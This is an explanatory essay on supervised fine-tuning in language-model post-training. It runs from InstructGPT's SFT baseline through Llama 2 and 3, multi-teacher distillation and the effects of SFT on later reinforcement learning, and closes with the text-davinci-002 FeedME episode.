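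A test of toxic language also suggests that the SFT model tended to write too little. When labelers judged how three 175-billion-parameter models continued potentially toxic sentences, the SFT model's continuations were the least toxic, but they fit the sentences worst and labelers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model gave very short or degenerate responses. A model trained mostly on very short demonstrations could well have learned to respond that way.

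The fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax" and worries that they would discourage people from adopting aligned models. Some of the loss was already present in the SFT baseline, which scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot SQuADv2, compared with 20.6 points below for PPO. On zero-shot DROP, most of the loss was already present in the SFT model. But with solved examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well on DROP as GPT-3, so the demonstrations seem to have changed how the model answers by default more than its ability to read and calculate.

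However, the SFT column describes the 16-epoch baseline, and the model PPO started from may not have had the same losses. Ouyang and colleagues report that in a longer run of PPO-ptx at 1.3 billion parameters, the policy began with better scores than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP and fell slightly below it during training. The SFT baseline of the same size scored well below GPT-3 on both in the zero-shot tests. Training the starting model for fewer epochs and with a little pretraining text may have been enough to avoid that loss.

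Pretraining text also accounted for most of the recovery in Step 3. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the pretraining coefficient γ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and labelers' ratings hardly depended on its exact value. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not reverse the losses, even with β at 100 times its usual value and plain GPT-3 as the reference, and the reward fell sharply. At 175 billion parameters, the recovery was incomplete on zero-shot DROP and translation.

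### Why the gap between SFT and PPO is hard to interpret

InstructGPT and the SFT baseline learned from different data, so InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the baseline doesn't isolate the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation. The SFT model trained on only 1,430 customer prompts, while the reward model trained on 26,584 and PPO used 31,144. Since the test prompts came from customers, InstructGPT had far more practice on the kind of request being tested. It also learned from all the rankings, in addition to the demonstrations.

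A fairer test would have had labelers spend the ranking hours writing more demonstrations for customer prompts, or would have fine-tuned the SFT model on the outputs they ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues mention something close to the second option, imitation using a subset of the comparison data, as future work. Without such a test, the gap reflects the combined effect of a different method and much extra data.

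Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, held the amount of data equal when comparing demonstrations with preference pairs. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on between 100 and 20,000 examples and varied the proportion of each kind. Instead of PPO, they mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more data, a greater share of preferences helped. On summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. This supports the view that preferences add something that more demonstrations would not. However, the comparison assumes that both kinds of example cost the same, and DPO learns from a fixed set of responses,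 while PPO keeps generating new ones.

InstructGPT's results also don't establish that PPO needed the demonstrations at all. Every starting model in the reported comparison had trained on them for at least one epoch, so the small differences among these models don't show how well PPO would work starting from GPT-3 itself. There is good theoretical reason to expect it to work poorly, because PPO can only strengthen responses that the policy actually produces. Jiang and colleagues consider SFT essential where a model rarely produces good ones. A model that answers a request about the moon landing with four more requests gives PPO few good responses to strengthen.

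GPT-3 with the prefix produced good responses more often, and would have been an obvious alternative starting point for reinforcement learning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a 2022 dialogue model that began reinforcement learning from a prompted model, but without a matching run from demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues tried DPO directly on base models, but it helped little on mathematics, where the base model often gave a one-word answer with no working. Using less than 10% of the data budget for demonstrations fixed most of the problem and raised mathematics scores by 15 to 20%. These demonstrations mainly taught the model the expected form of an answer, and fairly few were enough.

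## How later labs changed the recipe and adopted the term "SFT"

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and a long paper on how it turned them into chatbots (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Meta followed InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, but stopped collecting demonstrations fairly early and put most of its later annotation effort into preferences.

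### Llama 2's demonstrations

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data but found that much of the third-party data lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of those examples and hired vendors to write new ones. A few thousand new examples were enough to improve the results notably, and Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540.

Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. One published example is a rhyme for remembering the first ten elements of the periodic table. In another, the annotator asked for a brutal, profane roast and then wrote a polite refusal. Meta's demonstrations therefore included refusals, which OpenAI had put off teaching when it collected demonstrations for InstructGPT.

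Meta trained for two epochs, in batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens. To fill each sequence, the researchers joined prompts and answers end to end, with a special token between prompt and answer, and counted the loss only on the answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the joined text. The weight $m_t$ is 1 for an answer token and 0 for a prompt token, so the model learns to answer prompts without also learning to write them.

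Touvron and colleagues then compared human answers with the SFT model's own samples on 180 examples. They were surprised to find that the samples were often competitive, and they moved annotation effort from demonstrations to preferences. A hand check this small, with no published scores, is thin evidence for such a large decision, but they also had more general reasons. Annotators vary a lot in how they write, and a model that imitates them learns the poor answers too. The model's best work is also limited by what the best annotators can write, whereas people can often recognize the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either.

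### Llama 2's preference training

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. They worked in weekly batches. Meta kept supplying responses from its newest models because a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the text it scores changes.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since the two goals can conflict. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as that model. A reward model that lacks a fact can't tell a correct statement from an invented one and may reward the invented one. OpenAI had paired its largest InstructGPT policy with a much smaller reward model, which makes a mismatch in knowledge more likely.

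The chat model went through five versions of RLHF. Up to RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the latest 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest, as if it were a demonstration. After that, Meta also applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. Meta trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers too.

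Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on the best samples from the previous version, which made it worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions.

In human comparisons on about 4,000 prompts, the finished 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5%. These figures measure the whole recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the 27,540 demonstrations.

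### Who writes the demonstrations now

Llama 3, which Meta released a year later, relied much more on text written by models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still calls the stage SFT but notes that many of the training targets come from models. The multilingual SFT data was 2.4% human annotations, 44.2% data from existing language datasets, 34.6% translated reasoning data, and 18.8% data from rejection sampling.

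The reasons for using models differed by task. Few worked solutions to math problems existed, so Meta used Llama 3 to generate them and kept those that reached the correct answer and passed further checks. For very long documents, people would have had to do a lot of tedious reading, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate the questions, answers and summaries.

Meta also used Llama 3 to find questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. The model generated a question about a passage from its pretraining data, answered it several times, and graded the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal, which became the training target. Human writers would have trouble producing such data because they can't tell from a question alone whether a particular model can answer it correctly.

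People kept a larger role in teaching Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. Annotators chose between two messages at each step of a conversation and edited one if both had major problems. Rejection sampling had brought no gains on Meta's tool benchmarks.

Model-written answers are now the main source of SFT data, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF. Typically, a strong model writes variations on good prompts, which often come from people, and the same model or another answers them. Lambert still sees a need for human data on new kinds of tasks, currently such as professional work in healthcare and law.

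The datasets have also grown. InstructGPT's demonstrations total roughly half a million tokens, estimated from their average lengths. Lambert puts the SFT dataset for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, at about 300 million tokens, and the reasoning SFT dataset for Olmo 3, from about a year later, at about 20 billion. Part of the increase comes from longer answers, since demonstrations for reasoning models include the reasoning.

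### What comes after SFT

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the stages have changed since InstructGPT. The table follows the survey except for Llama 2, where the survey puts PPO in every round and Meta's paper does not. "Verifiable rewards" means that a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem, so no reward model is needed.

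| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling fine-tuning, later also PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modeling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected samples, more reinforcement learning |
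| Olmo 3, Think and Instruct versions | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| MiMo Flash v2 | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their outputs, more reinforcement learning |

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, also trained a model, R1-Zero, without SFT. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model using GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. InstructGPT's experiments had left open whether reinforcement learning could work without demonstrations, and R1-Zero shows that it can. However, R1-Zero's base model was far stronger than GPT-3, and its training used problems whose answers a program could check, whereas many requests from OpenAI's customers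 had no single correct answer.

DeepSeek still used SFT to train the full R1. Lambert and Timbers describe R1-Zero as a source of reasoning behavior for that run, which began with a "cold-start" SFT stage. R1 then went through SFT again after its first round of reinforcement learning. By that point, SFT was passing on behavior that reinforcement learning had produced, whereas in InstructGPT it trained the model on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning began.

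In several 2026 recipes, a lab trains separate specialist models for areas such as math, code and operating software, usually with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and then combines them into one. According to Lambert and Timbers, labs do this because training everything in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and because separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

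MiMo Flash v2 introduced the method they call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes its own response to a prompt, and the specialist for that area acts as the teacher. At each token, training reduces the quantity

$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to token $v$ as the next one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

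Like SFT, this gives the student model something to learn from at every token, but it trains the student on its own writing, including its mistakes.

DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra use the same method with more than ten teachers. GLM-5, from February 2026, instead goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent, and for general use. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also uses specialists, but combines them through ordinary SFT on their outputs.

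### How SFT affects later reinforcement learning

If SFT is mainly preparation for reinforcement learning, the model that scores best after SFT may not be the best one to train further. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using seven math benchmarks. In one set of runs with a Llama 3 model, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly during SFT but led to worse final results than training on a random selection.

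Training for more epochs could have the same effect. Eight epochs on the same data gave better scores after SFT than two, but worse ones after reinforcement learning. For a Qwen3 model, SFT substantially improved the scores but lowered the final result after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found useful warning signs in the loss on held-out examples and in the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Given these results, OpenAI's decision to start PPO from a two-epoch model looks sensible.

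In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a smaller experiment that makes one cause easy to see. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

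The demonstrations used one of two strategies, working forward through the operations or backward from the end. Either can solve both kinds of problem, but each is much easier for one kind. The researchers trained some models on forward solutions, some on backward solutions and some on a random mixture, with 2,048 demonstrations each time. All three groups scored about 80% after SFT. Reinforcement learning on harder problems then produced very different results:

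| Strategies in the demonstrations | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy on harder problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The models that had seen both strategies learned to choose the right one for each problem. The others never acquired the missing strategy, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge during reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that two SFT models with the same score can have very different potential to improve during reinforcement learning, but its task was too small and artificial to establish whether larger models ever invent strategies this way.

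In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles, varying the SFT loss and then applying identical reinforcement learning. For one Qwen3 model, the loss that gave the highest score after SFT gave the lowest score after reinforcement learning. That loss used only tokens to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability.

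Their explanation is that demonstrations from another model often continue in ways the trained model would never continue by itself. Reinforcement learning rarely visits those continuations, so practicing them is of little use. Their method, PEAR, keeps the weighted loss that Llama 2 used but gives each answer token the weight

$$m_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}$$

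where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If two tokens remain, with probability ratios of 0.5 and 0.4, and there is no discount, the current token gets a weight of 0.2. (In practice, PEAR also caps extreme values.) In the best case on the puzzles, the method raised accuracy after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%.

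Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, set the weights differently, using the token probabilities from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model. They report gains of up to 9.57 points after reinforcement learning. Both methods put less weight on demonstrations that are unlike what the model would write, which suggests that a well-written answer can still be a poor one to train on.

It is less clear when SFT is necessary. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that act as agents, reinforcement learning on search tasks without prior SFT led to more outputs that were badly formatted or cut off. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a short SFT stage on 600 examples made training more stable, but the model scored lower before and after reinforcement learning than one that skipped the stage. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which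 its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so it needed an SFT stage much less than GPT-3 would have.

### What "SFT" came to mean

After InstructGPT, developers adopted "SFT" as a standard name for the stage. Llama 2's paper has a section called "Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)". Lambert and Timbers use "SFT" in their outlines of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and nearly every 2026 recipe they cover. In May 2025, OpenAI still described its process as taking a pretrained base model and beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

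Lambert treats "instruction fine-tuning" and "SFT" as synonyms. The terms overlap heavily, but "instruction fine-tuning" describes what the model is supposed to learn, and "SFT" describes how it learns. Wang and colleagues, for example, use "SFT" for training on medical exam questions, where the goal is to answer correctly. Jiang and colleagues call SFT "closely related" to behavior cloning, an older term that emphasizes the expert whom the model copies.

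Even with these terms, writers differ on what to call training on a model's own best answers. Touvron and colleagues count rejection sampling fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning algorithm, although they say the training resembles SFT. Lambert and Timbers call the corresponding stage of DeepSeek-R1 "rejection-sampling SFT". In 2022, this ambiguity had already contributed to a long misunderstanding about OpenAI's models.

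### The text-davinci-002 episode

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it described RLHF as the core technique and wrote that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. Many readers assumed that the models they were using, text-davinci-001 and its successor text-davinci-002, had gone through RLHF.

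The essay "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" discusses text-davinci-002. Mode collapse means a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outcomes when more would be reasonable. RLHF seemed a natural explanation because next-token prediction trains a model to spread its probability as widely as the data warrant, while reinforcement learning trains it to concentrate on whatever scores well.

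In late 2022, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* retracted the attribution to RLHF, because its author had learned that text-davinci-002 was not trained that way. OpenAI's model index for researchers then identified the method as FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use PPO. FeedME resembles Llama 2's rejection sampling, except that people, rather than a reward model, judged the outputs.

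The argument resumed on the forum LessWrong in 2025, when one user accused OpenAI of having lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Another replied that the documentation was easy to misread, but that OpenAI had never explicitly said in it that text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model from the paper. The second user agreed that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had helped. The first user asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly during those months.

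The footnote makes it hard to prove an outright lie. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that used no reinforcement learning, and no reader could have learned from the announcement that it had been left out.

The mistake mattered because it blamed reinforcement learning for mode collapse that text-davinci-002 showed after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who believed it could have hoped to avoid the problem by using only SFT. Text-davinci-002 also came from a newer base model, GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI had not made public before the index, so comparisons with GPT-3 mixed the effects of fine-tuning with those of a different base model.

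RLHF may still have played an indirect part. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrow habits by imitating their outputs.
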